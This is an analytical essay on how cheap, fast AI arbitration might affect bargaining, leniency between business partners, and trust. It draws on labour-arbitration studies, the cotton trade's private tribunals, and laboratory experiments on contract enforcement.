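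A forecast brings the two sides' expectations closer only if both see it and it is based on the evidence the arbiter will use. If each firm asks privately and supplies only its own documents, each may get an encouraging answer, and the gap could widen. A forecast is also less useful if a claimant holds back its best evidence for the hearing. But a party with a strong case has good reason to disclose it early if the other side will believe the resulting forecast. Early disclosure would remove the disputes in Dorobiala and colleagues' model, whereas a lower price leaves them unchanged.

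Not everyone thinks predictable rulings are desirable. *Interest Arbitration, Outcomes, and the Incentive to Bargain* (Farber and Katz, 1979) studies interest arbitration, in which an arbitrator sets the terms of a new labour contract after a union and an employer fail to agree. It usually replaces the right to strike. A strike hurts both sides, which gives them a reason to settle. If arbitration costs almost nothing, they need another reason, which in the model is fear of a bad award.

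Let y_a be the share of the money that the union expects from the arbitrator, y_b the share that the employer expects the union to get, σ² the variance of the award, and r_a and r_b how strongly each side dislikes risk. The range of settlements that both prefer to arbitration then has a width of

(y_b − y_a) + ½σ²(r_a + r_b).

Like legal costs in the standard model, the second term widens the range of settlements that both sides would accept. Suppose both sides expect an even split, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the union is twice as risk-averse as the employer (r_a = 4, r_b = 2). The union will accept as little as 48 per cent, and the employer will concede up to 51. If experience with the arbitrator reduces the standard deviation to 2 points, the range shrinks from 3 points to about a tenth of a point. With no uncertainty, every settlement equals the award the arbitrator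 would have made.

Farber and Katz thought this would deprive the parties of the chance to take account of things only they know. They therefore advised against letting arbitrators mediate or otherwise reveal their thinking to the parties. An arbiter that answers questions in advance is nearly the opposite of what they recommended.

Their worry applies less where the parties can trade something besides money. In their model, a fixed sum is at stake, so whatever one side gains the other loses. But suppose the foundry knows it would have to pay an award of 60. It could offer to move the pump maker's next three batches to the front of the queue, which might cost the foundry 30 and be worth 80 to the pump maker. Both would prefer this to the award, however predictable the award is. A predictable arbiter also helps the side that is more afraid of risk. In the example above, the union gets 49.5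 per cent if the two sides split the range evenly, and it loses the other half a point because it fears risk more.

### Chilled talks and the narcotic effect

American labour relations offer decades of evidence on what happens when two parties who cannot easily leave each other can always get a ruling. Critics of interest arbitration feared a chilling effect, in which the parties stop making concessions because they expect the arbitrator to split the difference. If a union demands a rise of 8 per cent and the employer offers 2, the midpoint is 5. If the employer raises its offer to 3, the midpoint moves to 5.5 and the employer gets nothing in return. Critics also feared a narcotic effect, in which parties who have used arbitration come to depend on it.

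Final-offer arbitration is meant to reduce chilling. The arbitrator must choose one side's last offer unchanged, so an extreme offer is likely to lose. But arbitrators may never have split the difference as mechanically as the chilling argument requires. In pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police, Ashenfelter and Bloom found that arbitrators seemed to apply the same standards whether they were free to set the award or had to pick an offer. The designers of an AI arbiter could also prevent the problem by keeping settlement offers out of the file.

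In the laboratory, people reach fewer agreements when an arbitrator will decide for them if they fail to agree. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990) had pairs bargain over a sum of money, first with no arbitrator and then with one whose awards were drawn at random. Disputes were much rarer without an arbitrator, when a pair that failed to agree lost everything. They were also rarer when the awards varied more, as Farber and Katz would expect of people who dislike risk. Dorobiala and colleagues put the dispute rate under final-offer arbitration in that experiment, published in its final version in 1992, at 10 percentage points above the rate under ordinary arbitration with equally variable awards.

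The timing of the offers may explain that last result. In a 2024 experiment by Dorobiala and colleagues, the dispute rate was 15 points higher under final-offer arbitration than under ordinary arbitration when talks ended before the parties submitted their offers. When the parties could keep talking after seeing each other's offers, the rate was roughly the same, at 4 points lower. Real arbitration bodies usually leave time for such talks.

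Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, studied how pairs change with practice. Students divided 100 chips, each worth 24 cents, with the same anonymous partner twelve times. Each proposed a split, saw the other's proposal, and either accepted it or insisted on their own. If both insisted, there was a dispute. In one group of 25 pairs, a dispute left both with nothing. In another group of 25, an arbitrator gave each an average of 45 chips and never more than 50, so an equal split was always at least as good as a ruling.

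| | Disputes, rounds 1–6 | Disputes, rounds 7–12 | Average chips lost per round, rounds 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arbitrator | 18% | 7% | about 7 |
| Arbitrator | 37% | 22% | about 2 |

The arbitrator's presence raised disputes from the start and slowed the pairs' learning. Each past dispute lowered the chance of another by about 16 percentage points without an arbitrator and about 10 points with one, although the difference is not statistically significant in the simplest of Bolton and Katok's three estimates. They regard this slower learning as the real narcotic effect. Pairs with an arbitrator did still learn, and the last column, calculated from the dispute rates and average awards, suggests that they were better off, losing about a third as much as pairs without one despite having three times as many disputes. That is a good result for partners who value only the chips, but a worse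 one if learning to settle would help them later in a dispute that no arbiter can decide.

Outside the laboratory, evidence on dependence comes mainly from New York State, where police and firefighters may not strike. Their unresolved pay disputes went only to mediation and non-binding reports until 1974, when state law began sending them to binding arbitration. In *Estimating the Narcotic Effect of Public Sector Impasse Procedures*, Butler and Ehrenberg (1981) reanalysed the bargaining histories from 1968 to 1976 to test whether one deadlock made the next more likely for the same city and union. They wanted to separate this effect from other conditions that could cause repeated deadlocks, such as a difficult union and a poor budget. They found that a deadlock made the next one more likely in the early years, but less likely later.

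Thomas Kochan and Jean Baderschneider, who had collected the data, objected in a reply to Butler and Ehrenberg. Over the first five rounds of bargaining, the share of negotiations that ended in deadlock had risen from 41 to 65 per cent. The new method relied only on parties whose behaviour had changed, so it left out places like Buffalo, which had deadlocked every time. In Kochan and Baderschneider's fuller sample, 37 bargaining units had deadlocked in each of the last three rounds. They also failed to reproduce the later reversal. Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of "dependence". Most of the rise came before 1974, when the procedures did not yet end in a binding award, so it is weak evidence about binding rulings.

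Longer-term evidence counts against lasting dependence on arbitration. *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration* (Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues, 2009) compared the first three years of binding arbitration with the period from 1995 to 2007.

| | 1974–76 | 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Police negotiations that reached deadlock | 74% | 40% |
| Firefighter negotiations that reached deadlock | 57% | 28% |
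| Police contracts set by an arbitrator | 31% | 9% |
| Firefighter contracts set by an arbitrator | 26% | 7% |

The later percentages rest on an estimate of how many contracts came up each year, and a flood destroyed many of the records from the years between. Still, a miscount is unlikely to explain such a large decline. Buffalo, Syracuse and Rochester remained heavy users, so the worst relationships did not improve with the rest.

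The contract terms also fit Farber and Katz's prediction. Between 2001 and 2006, police pay rose 3.3 to 3.6 per cent a year across the steps of the salary scale, whether the parties negotiated the rise or an arbitrator set it. In New Jersey from 1993 to 2007, negotiated rises averaged 3.70 per cent and awards averaged 3.63 per cent. Negotiated rises and awards influenced each other, because the law required arbitrators to consider what comparable workers earned.

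New York's arbitrators were never instant, however, and the time to complete a case grew substantially over the three decades. Some unions and towns may have settled to avoid the wait, and a fast arbiter would remove that pressure. The fall in awards therefore shows that parties can have access to binding arbitration without relying on it, but not that they would do the same if a ruling took an hour.

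### Claims that write themselves

AI may make it cheap to bring a claim well before it makes it cheap to decide one. David Hoffman's *Cheap Compute, Multiplying Contract Disputes* (2026) describes how this could change disputes between consumers and companies. Companies used to have an advantage because only they could afford lawyers. Now a customer can have a chatbot draft a legal letter for almost nothing, the company's bot can reply, and the dispute can escalate. Hoffman expects the two sides to put a lot of effort into arguing over words like "timely" and "reasonable" in contracts that nobody read. He expects companies to then redraft the contracts, which will shift power slightly towards them with no obvious gain to anyone else.

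Hoffman's argument is about costs and doesn't include a count of disputes, but similar things have happened elsewhere. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues explain that when AI writes a tailored cover letter for each vacancy, every applicant has reason to send more applications, and employers have more trouble finding the right person. Part of the problem is that effort used to be evidence of interest. A customer who spent an evening writing a complaint probably cared about it, but a company cannot infer that from a letter a bot wrote in seconds. AI agents can also haggle for longer and in many negotiations at once, because they use computing power instead of a person's time.

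An automated arbiter might cut such an exchange short. If either side can get a ruling after the first letter, the next nine letters are pointless. But the two sides could then compete over evidence instead, each paying for a longer file and a more careful search for favourable precedents. Cheap rulings end this escalation only if extra effort stops changing the result, which requires a very accurate arbiter.

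Hoffman also doubts that the present balance will last, arguing that AI companies sell computing power below its long-run cost and that when prices rise, large firms will be able to afford much more of it than their customers. But a letter needs so little computing power that prices would have to rise a great deal before people stopped sending letters. The argument is more convincing for contests in which the side that spends more tends to win.

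### What a fee keeps out

The usual response to too many cheap requests is to charge for them, on the principle that people should pay for the burden they put on others. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to do this, for example by charging for each social media post, and they note that the internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI programs for reading their pages. Researchers have also tried a complaint fee in a simulated market of AI agents.

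In the settlement model, a fee restores some of the cost that technology removed. Suppose the pump maker puts its chance of winning at 0.65, the foundry puts the pump maker's chance at 0.50, and a ruling costs each side 1. A filing fee of 13 is then just enough to allow a settlement, because the pump maker will accept 51, which is the most the foundry will pay. But the same fee can make small claims not worth filing. The loser could instead be charged a percentage of the claim. At 18 per cent, the pump maker will accept 57.7 and the foundry will pay up to 60, so they settle for more than the 51 they would agree on under the filing fee. The next table gives the smallest claim worth filing under each rule, for claimants who weigh only the average result.

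| Claimant's chance of winning | No fee | 13 to file | Loser pays 18% of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.1 | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| 65% | 1.5 | 21.5 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 20 | 280 | never worth filing |

The filing fee shuts out a nearly certain claim for 10 but lets through a nearly hopeless one for 300. The charge on the loser works much better, since it makes any claim with less than about a 15 per cent chance of success lose money on average and hardly affects good ones. It also discourages people from inflating their claims.

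A charge on losing claims has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. Somebody with little money may drop a fair claim for fear of the charge. People who have been wronged but can't prove it will lose and have to pay as well. An advance forecast would help with the first problem, because a claimant could learn the likely result before risking anything. It would not help people who lack proof, and the charge would leave them relying even more on the other side's goodwill. Forethought's proposal to penalise only those who have very probably submitted fraudulent evidence avoids charging these people, but it does nothing about honest claims that are weak.

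The charge must fall on bad defences as well. Suppose an insurer refuses valid claims worth 200 each, knowing that some customers will give up. If a ruling costs the insurer 1 and there is no penalty, refusing saves it money unless more than 99 per cent of customers persist. With an 18 per cent charge on the loser, refusing stops saving money when about 84 per cent persist. Few customers persist today, but software that appealed every refusal automatically could bring the share close to 100 per cent, making it cheaper for the insurer to pay valid claims at once. Many disputes would disappear because the conduct behind them was no longer profitable. This depends on customers being able to afford the software, so Hoffman considers subsidised computing power for legal aid groups, while admitting that this is hard to reconcile with the view that consumer bots mostly waste effort. Hoffman prefers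 that states measure and publish how hard each company makes it to complain, with standards such as giving reasons for every refusal and an appeal procedure that customers can find within three clicks.

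## Can partners still be lenient when either can ask for a ruling at any time?

A fee can discourage weak claims, but long-standing partners also leave many strong claims unfiled to protect the relationship. That is easy to understand when a lawsuit takes years. If the pump maker could get a ruling by evening, every late batch would make it choose between filing a claim and forgiving the delay. American cotton merchants have long faced a slower version of this choice because their trade runs its own quick, inexpensive tribunals, and they still forgive a good deal.

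### A trade with its own judges

In *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001), the law professor Lisa Bernstein studied two of these tribunals through case files, interviews and surveys. The Board of Appeals handles disputes between cotton merchants and the textile mills they supply. Its two arbitrators, one from each side of the trade, decide from documents alone, with the parties' names removed. In the 1990s a member paid $400 to file, which was refunded if the member won. Evidence closed within 15 to 30 days, and a decision followed as soon as possible. The Memphis Cotton Exchange has a separate tribunal of seven, which mostly hears merchants' claims against one another. It holds hearings, and its cases took an average of 39 days between 1978 and 1991.

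The cost of a ruling is unlikely to have deterred many firms, since the sums in dispute could be large. In one 1996 case, the buyer claimed $158,500 for knock-on losses alone. Yet each tribunal decided only about two cases a year.

Firms usually excused each other's lapses before going to arbitration. In the Memphis case files from 1944 to 1990, Bernstein found that merchants routinely accepted late payment or late cotton, extended deadlines, cancelled deals and took substitute goods, often several times before anyone filed. In a case that reached the Board of Appeals in 1995, the seller had repeatedly rewritten the payment schedule, and the buyer kept missing the new dates. Case files cover only the relationships that went wrong, but most of the mills Bernstein surveyed also said they tried to work out a dispute with the merchant before doing anything else. A few added that if they went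 to arbitration and the merchant paid the award, they would probably stop trading with it for a season or two and then resume.

A firm that insisted on its rights could get worse terms in later deals. One year in the early 1990s, bad weather made a certain quality of cotton scarce after merchants had promised to deliver it. Many mills accepted a different type at a different price, but some would not or could not. A mill representative told Bernstein that merchants then became reluctant to sign long contracts with those mills, though they still signed short ones. Merchants also said they charged inflexible mills more.

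The Board of Appeals heard only 28 cases between 1975 and 1996, mostly from relationships that were over. In 54 per cent of them, the parties clearly did not mean to deal with each other again, usually because one was insolvent, had closed its cotton office, had changed hands or had lost the person who handled the deal to retirement. Another 18 per cent arguably belong with these, because they arose from a government subsidy programme that made large sums depend on who held the cotton on a particular day, which gave one side enough reason to sacrifice the relationship. The remaining 27 per cent, fewer than ten cases, were mainly factual disputes about late payment and late delivery. The numbers are small, but the pattern fits the rule Macaulay repeated from Trubek, that firms litigate when the relationship is worth little to them, even though a ruling here was cheap.

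### The waiver problem

In an ordinary American court, a firm can lose its rights by being lenient. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most sales of goods, courts read a contract in light of how the parties have behaved under it and under earlier contracts. A buyer that has accepted four late deliveries without complaint may therefore have given up its right to enforce the delivery date, which lawyers call a waiver.

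Bernstein illustrates the effect with a lorry that reaches a mill an hour after closing time on a Friday. The manager of the loading dock is still there and could easily let the driver unload, which would save the merchant from paying for the lorry to wait all weekend. But he may refuse if he thinks that a favour tonight could oblige the mill to stay open on other Fridays. One favour does not create such a duty under the Code, but he cannot be sure what his colleagues have agreed to on other evenings. He could ask the driver to sign a form saying that this was an exception, but that would add paperwork and put some strain on the friendly relations that help the work run smoothly.

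Cheap rulings can make this problem worse. Suppose that excusing a late batch costs the pump maker 3, that it expects favours worth 8 in return, and that the right to on-time delivery is worth 200 to it over the rest of the contract. The table compares a slow court with two cheap arbiters. The second column gives the chance that the foundry later claims waiver and wins. With a slow court this chance is small, partly because the foundry would seldom bother to sue.

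| | Chance of losing the right | Expected cost of excusing the batch | Does the pump maker excuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow court that counts past leniency | 1% | 3 + 2 = 5 | Yes |
| Cheap arbiter that counts past leniency | 5% | 3 + 10 = 13 | No |
| Cheap arbiter that ignores past leniency | 0% | 3 | Yes |

The cotton tribunals resemble the arbiter in the last row. They hold the parties to the written contract and the trade rules, whatever the parties have let each other do in the past. Bernstein asked ten merchants who had served as arbitrators in Memphis whether they would put an informal understanding ahead of a trade rule if the parties could prove they had always acted on the understanding. Seven said no, two said yes, and one said it would depend on who the parties were. So a mill can accept late cotton all spring and still demand on-time delivery in the summer.

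Bernstein's explanation is that business partners have two sets of norms. Relationship-preserving norms are the flexible understandings they follow while they expect to keep dealing with each other, such as accepting a delivery a few days late. End-game norms are the terms they want a third party to apply once the relationship has broken down or is about to. One mill executive told Bernstein that most mills and merchants had unwritten understandings "to a limit", but that he would invoke the trade rules at once if a merchant turned out to have bad intentions. In *Merchant law in a merchant court*, an earlier study of the grain trade, Bernstein argues that judges who follow the Code will often settle end-game disputes by relationship-preserving norms. Partners who foresee this have a reason to be less flexible while they are still on good terms.

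The cotton tribunals' approach protects lenient firms but can hurt partners that rely on their leniency. In a 1957 case, a seller said one of the buyer's employees had told it to take all the time it needed. The arbitrators held the seller to the original date, reasoning that any change belonged in the contract. A cynical buyer could exploit this by encouraging a supplier to be late, then suing when the market price moved in the buyer's favour.

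Traders who know the rule can protect themselves by getting important changes in writing. Deadlines also help. The Memphis rules require a firm to report a claim within thirty days, so it cannot overlook late deliveries for two years and then claim for all of them when it wants to leave. An automated arbiter with complete records and no such deadline would allow that. For leniency to be safe for both sides, excusing a breach should not change the contract's future terms, and the claim for that breach should lapse soon.

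Forethought's arbiter, which reads the parties' messages and looks for the fairest outcome, would probably lean the other way. It might well have found for the seller in 1957, and many people would think that right. But then the pump maker's purchasing agent would have to be careful about answering "no problem" to a request for more time. Software could attach a note to every such message saying that the favour set no precedent. That would remove the burden of the loading dock manager's form, though people might still hesitate to grant favours. It would be simpler for the two firms to tell the arbiter, when they sign up, to ignore past favours unless both firms have marked them as permanent changes.

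### What the tribunals do between cases

A tribunal that decides two cases a year can still affect how the rest of the trade behaves. Cotton merchants gossip a great deal, and a merchant can lose business when another speaks badly of him. According to Bernstein, cheap arbitration somewhat limits the harm from baseless gossip, because the victim can ask why his accuser never took him to arbitration. Bernstein infers this from how the trade works and does not measure the effect.

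If a ruling cost five dollars and took an afternoon, victims would find it harder to explain why they hadn't sought one, which might discourage leniency. Suppose the pump maker excuses three late batches, loses patience after the fourth, and warns other buyers about the foundry. Those buyers may ask why it never filed a claim, and take its patience as a sign that nothing was wrong. A firm with a true complaint that it couldn't prove would struggle with the same question. Cotton traders know that their peers often forgive, so they probably can't infer much from an unfiled claim about whether the grievance was real. An arbiter would threaten leniency more in a market where people came to expect every real grievance to end in a filing.

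The trade also has a separate board that decides only whether a shipment was of the promised quality. Graders have traditionally judged cotton by sight and touch, so two honest experts can disagree about the same bale, and good cotton can be damaged on the way. A seller who knows she shipped good cotton may think a complaining buyer is trying to cheat her, while the buyer thinks she has cheated him, and each may then retaliate. Either can instead send the cotton to the board for a quick and cheap answer, without accusing the other of a breach. If the board finds the cotton below standard, the seller can replace it or offer a lower price. Bernstein reports that traders do not resent these requests unless someone makes them too often. The board can tell the buyer whether the cotton fell short but not whether the seller shipped poor cotton on purpose, so he must still decide how much to forgive.

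Even after a serious breach, the prospect of a ruling can bring two firms back together. Suppose an arbitrator would award the victim 100, and the victim's complaints to other traders would cost the firm in breach another 40. That firm would pay up to 140 to avoid both, and the victim would accept anything over 100. But the victim could take the money and complain anyway. Bernstein points out that signing a new contract straight away can solve this, since nobody will believe a trader who calls a firm untrustworthy and keeps doing business with it. The two firms therefore have to keep trading if they want to share the 40 saved by avoiding the complaints.

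Some Memphis arbitrators have deliberately left part of a dispute for the parties to settle. In a 1991 case, they decided who was liable and told the two firms to agree on the amount. An executive of the Exchange confirmed that restoring cooperation was an important reason for such decisions. A program that calculates the exact sum in seconds would take that task away from the parties, unless its designers left it to them.

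### How far cotton is a guide

The law professor Jason Johnston (2001), in *Should the Law Ignore Commercial Norms?*, admired Bernstein's study but doubted some of its conclusions, including that cotton arbitrators stick to the letter of the rules more than judges do. Bernstein found that only three of 91 Memphis opinions from 1944 to 1991 mentioned custom, but did not count how often judges mention it in similar cases. The small number of arbitrations also doesn't prove much by itself, because most commercial disputes that could go to the public courts end informally too.

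These objections weaken the comparison with courts more than the account of the tribunals. Johnston also claims that Bernstein cites 91 cases in which arbitrators apparently split the difference out of fairness. That would undermine the account, but 91 is the total number of Memphis opinions in the published study, which refers to only a few compromises. Bernstein concedes that expert arbitrators may weigh the background of a deal in ways their opinions don't show. But they sometimes followed a rule while objecting to the result. In 1987 the Board of Appeals thought its own decision so unjust that it added a recommendation that the seller give the buyer a discount other sellers were offering at the time. The seller was free to ignore it, and arbitrators who felt free to bend the rules would not have needed to rely on a recommendation.

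Johnston agrees about the waiver problem, but for a somewhat different reason. He thinks courts are too likely to misjudge what two firms said and did, so a firm that failed to get a term into the contract can later pretend that it was always understood. An AI arbiter with every message and delivery record might make far fewer such mistakes. That would partly answer Johnston's objection but not Bernstein's, because the loading dock manager is afraid that somebody will correctly find that the mill stayed open late last Friday and hold it to that.

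A rule that suits cotton merchants may not suit strangers. Memphis merchants long had their offices on the same street, belonged to the same associations and took over customers from their fathers. Expulsion from a merchants' association could put a merchant out of business. Johnston argues that such closed trades are unusual. In an open market with many buyers and sellers, a cheat can move on to people who have never heard of him, so informal sanctions are weak and a tribunal has little reason to leave room for them. In such a market, the tribunal should punish sharp practice directly, as long as it can identify the practice accurately. This would also help honest newcomers, since buyers would risk less by trying them.

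The cotton trade offers some evidence of what happens when a trade outgrows its community. After one collapse in world prices, ABA Journal's *Cotton Price Free Fall Puts Trade Group Arbitration at Center* quoted an unnamed spinner saying buyers had cancelled shipments worth more than $500 million. The trade magazine Cotton Grower complained in *Harmonization of Rules in International Cotton Trade* that textile production in developing countries had grown faster than respect for contracts, trade rules and arbitration awards. Neither source is impartial, and a large enough fall in prices can tempt even old friends to break a contract. But both accounts suggest that the tribunals' good record at home owed much to the merchants' ties with one another, which an arbiter open to everyone would not create.

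Strangers show each other little leniency at first, so they have little to lose. It is unclear whether they can still become partners who forgive each other. Johnston's analysis suggests that reliable rulings could make this harder. Suppose a mill could gain $100 by falsely complaining about a delivery, but an arbiter would always catch the lie. Every mill would then behave honestly, and the merchant would not learn which ones would be honest without the arbiter. Johnston concludes that the law should leave some minor cheating unpunished, so that people can show what they are like. The Memphis merchants can achieve something similar without changing the law, by letting a small breach go and seeing whether the other side makes amends or tries it again. They can still file after the next breach.

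The grain trade's national association has arbitrated disputes since 1896, and Bernstein found that its arbitrators, like those in cotton, refuse to let past conduct override written terms. Her later report, *The NGFA Arbitration System at Work* (Bernstein, 2007), concludes that most trade associations' systems share the core elements of the grain trade's. So experienced traders in more than one industry have chosen strict arbiters. But they did so as members of associations, and their choice doesn't show what a pump maker and a foundry on opposite sides of the world would want.

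### Disputes that no court will hear

Some relationships depend on having no outside judge, as the economist Oliver Williamson pointed out in *Comparative Economic Organization* (1991). If an independent foundry delivers late to a pump maker, a court will hear the pump maker's claim. If the foundry is a division of the pump maker's own company, the court will refuse, even though the delay and the loss may be identical. The two divisions have to take the dispute to the managers above them, whose decision is final. Williamson called this the law of forbearance, meaning that the courts hold back, whereas in the cotton trade the partners do.

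Williamson gave two reasons for the courts' refusal. People inside a company know a great deal about their dispute that would be expensive to explain to a judge, and managers would lose authority if the losing side could appeal to an outsider. An AI arbiter that already had the company's records would weaken the first reason but not the second. A manager may want one division to take a loss this month to benefit the company as a whole, and plan to make it up to that division later. If the division could get an enforceable award against another division, the manager could no longer arrange such exchanges.

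Independent firms can reproduce some of this by agreeing on matters that neither may take to the arbiter. The foundry and the pump maker might agree, for example, that their managers will sort out delays of under a week. The Board of Appeals reserves the right to turn a case away, and in 1981 it declined one because its members knew of no trade rule that covered the dispute. An arbiter that aims at the fairest result in every case would hear such disputes unless the parties had agreed to exclude them.

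### Rulings that nobody asks for

In all these examples someone has to decide to file. Smart contracts, programs that carry out the terms of an agreement by themselves, remove that decision. Karen Levy argued in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* (2017) that automatic enforcement is based on a misunderstanding of what people use contracts for. People sometimes include terms they know no court would enforce, keep others vague on purpose, and write enforceable terms they never mean to enforce. A buyer may include a harsh clause on lateness to show that punctuality matters, or to have something to fall back on if the supplier turns out to be untrustworthy.

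Suppose the foundry's contract takes one per cent off the price for each day of delay. When the batch arrives nine days late, a program withholds nine per cent before the purchasing agent hears about the delay. Because the program has enforced the written terms every time, the buyer does not risk waiving them. But the agent can no longer ask what went wrong before the program imposes the penalty.

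The agent could still send the money back, much as Macaulay's Polish managers cancelled penalties at the end of the year. An automatic penalty might even cause less offence than a claim, because nobody at the pump maker chose to impose it. But the agent now has to act to forgive, where before he could do nothing, and he may have to justify a refund to his superiors. One cotton merchant told Bernstein that people in large firms had become keener to prove themselves right, because jobs no longer lasted for life and they needed to protect themselves. Such an employee would find it easier to leave a penalty in place than to explain a refund. The two firms would also lose a warning signal. When a cotton mill starts to insist on the rules, the merchant can tell that its patience has run out, but a program that applies them every time gives no such warning.

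The partners could avoid most of this by automating the findings and leaving the awards to people. The cotton trade has moved partway toward this with machines that grade fibre more objectively than a human expert. Bernstein thought that as the machines became cheaper, they might make existing relationships more stable, because partners would disagree less often about what had happened. They might also lead the trade to rely more on formal contracts, since buyers would depend less on a seller's reputation. In the foundry's case, an arbiter could record the nine-day delay and the furnace failure that caused it, work out what the contract allows, and award nothing unless the pump maker asks within thirty days. The purchasing agent would then know what he was giving up if he phoned the foundry instead of asking for the award.

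## Do people trust and cooperate less when a third party enforces the deal?

A purchasing agent who knows what award he could claim may still phone the foundry, but he may think differently of the people who answer. By Johnston's reasoning, he learns less about them from an on-time delivery if an arbiter would have punished a late one. Laboratory experiments can test whether this matters by giving people an enforcer and then taking it away. The results depend mostly on whether the enforcement is reliable and strong enough to secure full cooperation. People often do only what they must when it isn't, but enforcement they can rely on often does little harm and can even make them more cooperative in dealings it doesn't cover.

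### Promises that a court enforces half the time

Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, had 154 people at Berkeley and Harvard play a contract game. One player, the client, chooses whether to enter a contract with another, the contractor. If she stays out, each gets 50 cents. If she enters and he performs, each gets $1.50. If he breaches, a card is drawn to determine whether he is caught. If he is caught, she still gets $1.50 and he gets $1.20, because he pays the legal costs. If he isn't, she gets 20 cents and he gets $2.50.

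The chance of enforcement was 10, 50 or 90 per cent. The table gives the average result of a breach for each side.

| Chance of enforcement | Contractor who breaches (performing pays $1.50) | Client whose contractor breaches (staying out pays $0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.37 | $0.33 |
| 50% | $1.85 | $0.85 |
| 90% | $1.33 | $1.37 |

At 90 per cent, breaching doesn't pay, so even a contractor who cares only about money performs. At 10 per cent, breaching pays very well, and a client who expects it should stay out of the contract. At 50 per cent, breaching still pays, but the client does better by entering the contract even if she is certain the contractor will breach, so she has no reason to ask what sort of person he is.

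That indifference is central to their theory of how preferences change. They suppose that some contractors are honest, meaning that they dislike breaking a contract more than they value the money they would gain by it, while others care only about money. Whichever type earns more becomes more common. Under weak enforcement, clients deal only with contractors they believe to be honest, so honest contractors get the work and honesty spreads. Under moderate enforcement, clients deal with everyone, cheats earn more, and honesty dies out. Under strong enforcement, both types behave alike and earn the same, so neither becomes more common. Economists call it "crowding out" when formal enforcement reduces voluntary cooperation, and "crowding in" when formal enforcement increases it.

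To test this, they had each group play three rounds at one level of enforcement, then six at 10 per cent. Players were anonymous, and in all but one session they changed partners every round. If only current incentives mattered, the first three rounds would not affect play in the last six. The percentages below come from the paper's round-by-round counts for the sessions with changing partners.

| Enforcement in rounds 1–3 | Clients who entered, rounds 1–3 | Contracts performed, rounds 1–3 | Contracts performed, rounds 4–9, Berkeley | Contracts performed, rounds 4–9, Harvard |
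|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 51% | 82% | 65% |
| 50% | 93% | 32% | 32% | 88% |
| 90% | 100% | 86% | 52% | no session |

In the early rounds, contractors behaved worst under middling enforcement, as predicted. Nearly all clients entered contracts, and contractors cheated two thirds of them. Once enforcement fell to 10 per cent for everyone, the share of contracts that contractors performed rose from 41 per cent in round 4 to 77 per cent in round 9. Of the 69 contractors, 33 switched from breaching to performing and never switched back, although breaching would have paid them more.

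The evidence that middling enforcement does lasting damage is weaker. At Berkeley, contractors who had experienced it later performed far fewer contracts than those who had known only weak enforcement, but at Harvard they performed more. The paper's regressions, which pool the two universities and allow for differences between individuals, find that a longer history of weak enforcement made contractors more trustworthy. The pooled result comes from only five sessions, though, so one unusual group could change it a lot.

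It is also unclear why contractors improved. In the theory, honesty spreads because clients can recognise honest people, but clients in the experiment learned only how many contracts the whole room had performed. Bohnet and colleagues call this a conservative test, but an appendix to their paper shows that when clients have no information about individuals, cheats should outcompete honest people even under weak enforcement. Perhaps contractors noticed that clients were staying away and behaved better to bring them back. That would explain the middle rounds but not the last one, when contractors had no future clients to attract yet performed more reliably than in any earlier round.

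In the model, a cheap arbiter has to be more reliable than an expensive one to deter the same breach, unless the loser also pays a penalty, such as a percentage of the claim. A contractor who breaches gains an extra $1 if he escapes enforcement and loses 30 cents in legal costs if he doesn't, so breaching stops paying only when the chance of enforcement exceeds 1/(1 + 0.3), or 77 per cent. If the ruling cost him 3 cents, the threshold would be 1/(1 + 0.03), or 97 per cent. Clients would still enter contracts carelessly at any chance of enforcement above 23 per cent, so the range in which clients are careless and contractors cheat would widen from 23–77 per cent to 23–97 per cent.

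These results all concern strangers. In the one session with fixed partners, eight pairs completed 22 of 24 possible contracts with enforcement at 50 per cent, the level at which strangers behaved worst. All eight pairs cooperated in the second-to-last round, and no client entered a contract in the last round. This is only one small session, but it suggests that unreliable enforcement does little harm while both sides have future business to protect.

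### What people believe before they start

In that game, the enforcer acts on the person who is tempted to cheat. An enforcer can also guarantee the other side's promise, for example by making sure the pump maker pays a good price for good castings. The foundry may then take extra care in return, but only if the pump maker trusts it enough to offer that price.

Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, varied trust and enforcement separately. They ran 37 markets in Zurich, each with seven buyers and ten sellers, for a total of 629 people. A buyer offered a price and asked for a quality between 1 and 9, but a seller who accepted could deliver any quality. Higher quality cost the seller more and raised the chance that the buyer received something worth 100 instead of 10. The buyer saw only that value, so a bad result could reflect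 either low quality or bad luck.

To vary trust, the experimenters showed buyers real results from an earlier market. Some buyers saw sellers who had delivered high quality when the price was high, and others saw sellers who had delivered fairly low quality at any price. Sellers saw neither example. Most markets ran for fifteen rounds, under one of three sets of rules.

| Enforcement | Rules | Average quality, trusting buyers | Average quality, wary buyers |
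|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Buyers can pay less than they promised; identities change every round | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Medium | Buyers must pay the promised price; identities change every round | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Strong | Buyers must pay the promised price and can recognise sellers they have used before | 5.5 | 3.3 |

Under weak enforcement, trust had no benefit. Buyers promised high prices but paid them in only 11 to 13 per cent of deals, and sellers soon stopped responding to promises. Under medium enforcement, trusting buyers offered about twice as much as wary ones. Some sellers responded with good work, but others took the money and delivered the minimum. Buyers lost money on average when they paid high prices, so they gradually cut their offers, and most of the benefit of trust disappeared.

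Under strong enforcement the benefit lasted, because buyers could find out which sellers were worth paying. Trusting buyers offered about 41 to a new seller and about 50 to one they returned to. A bad result made them 28 percentage points more likely to drop the seller. When they paid more than 50, sellers delivered a quality of at least 6 in 88 per cent of cases, excluding the final rounds, when cooperation declined. In two markets that ran for 25 rounds, quality stayed high until near the end.

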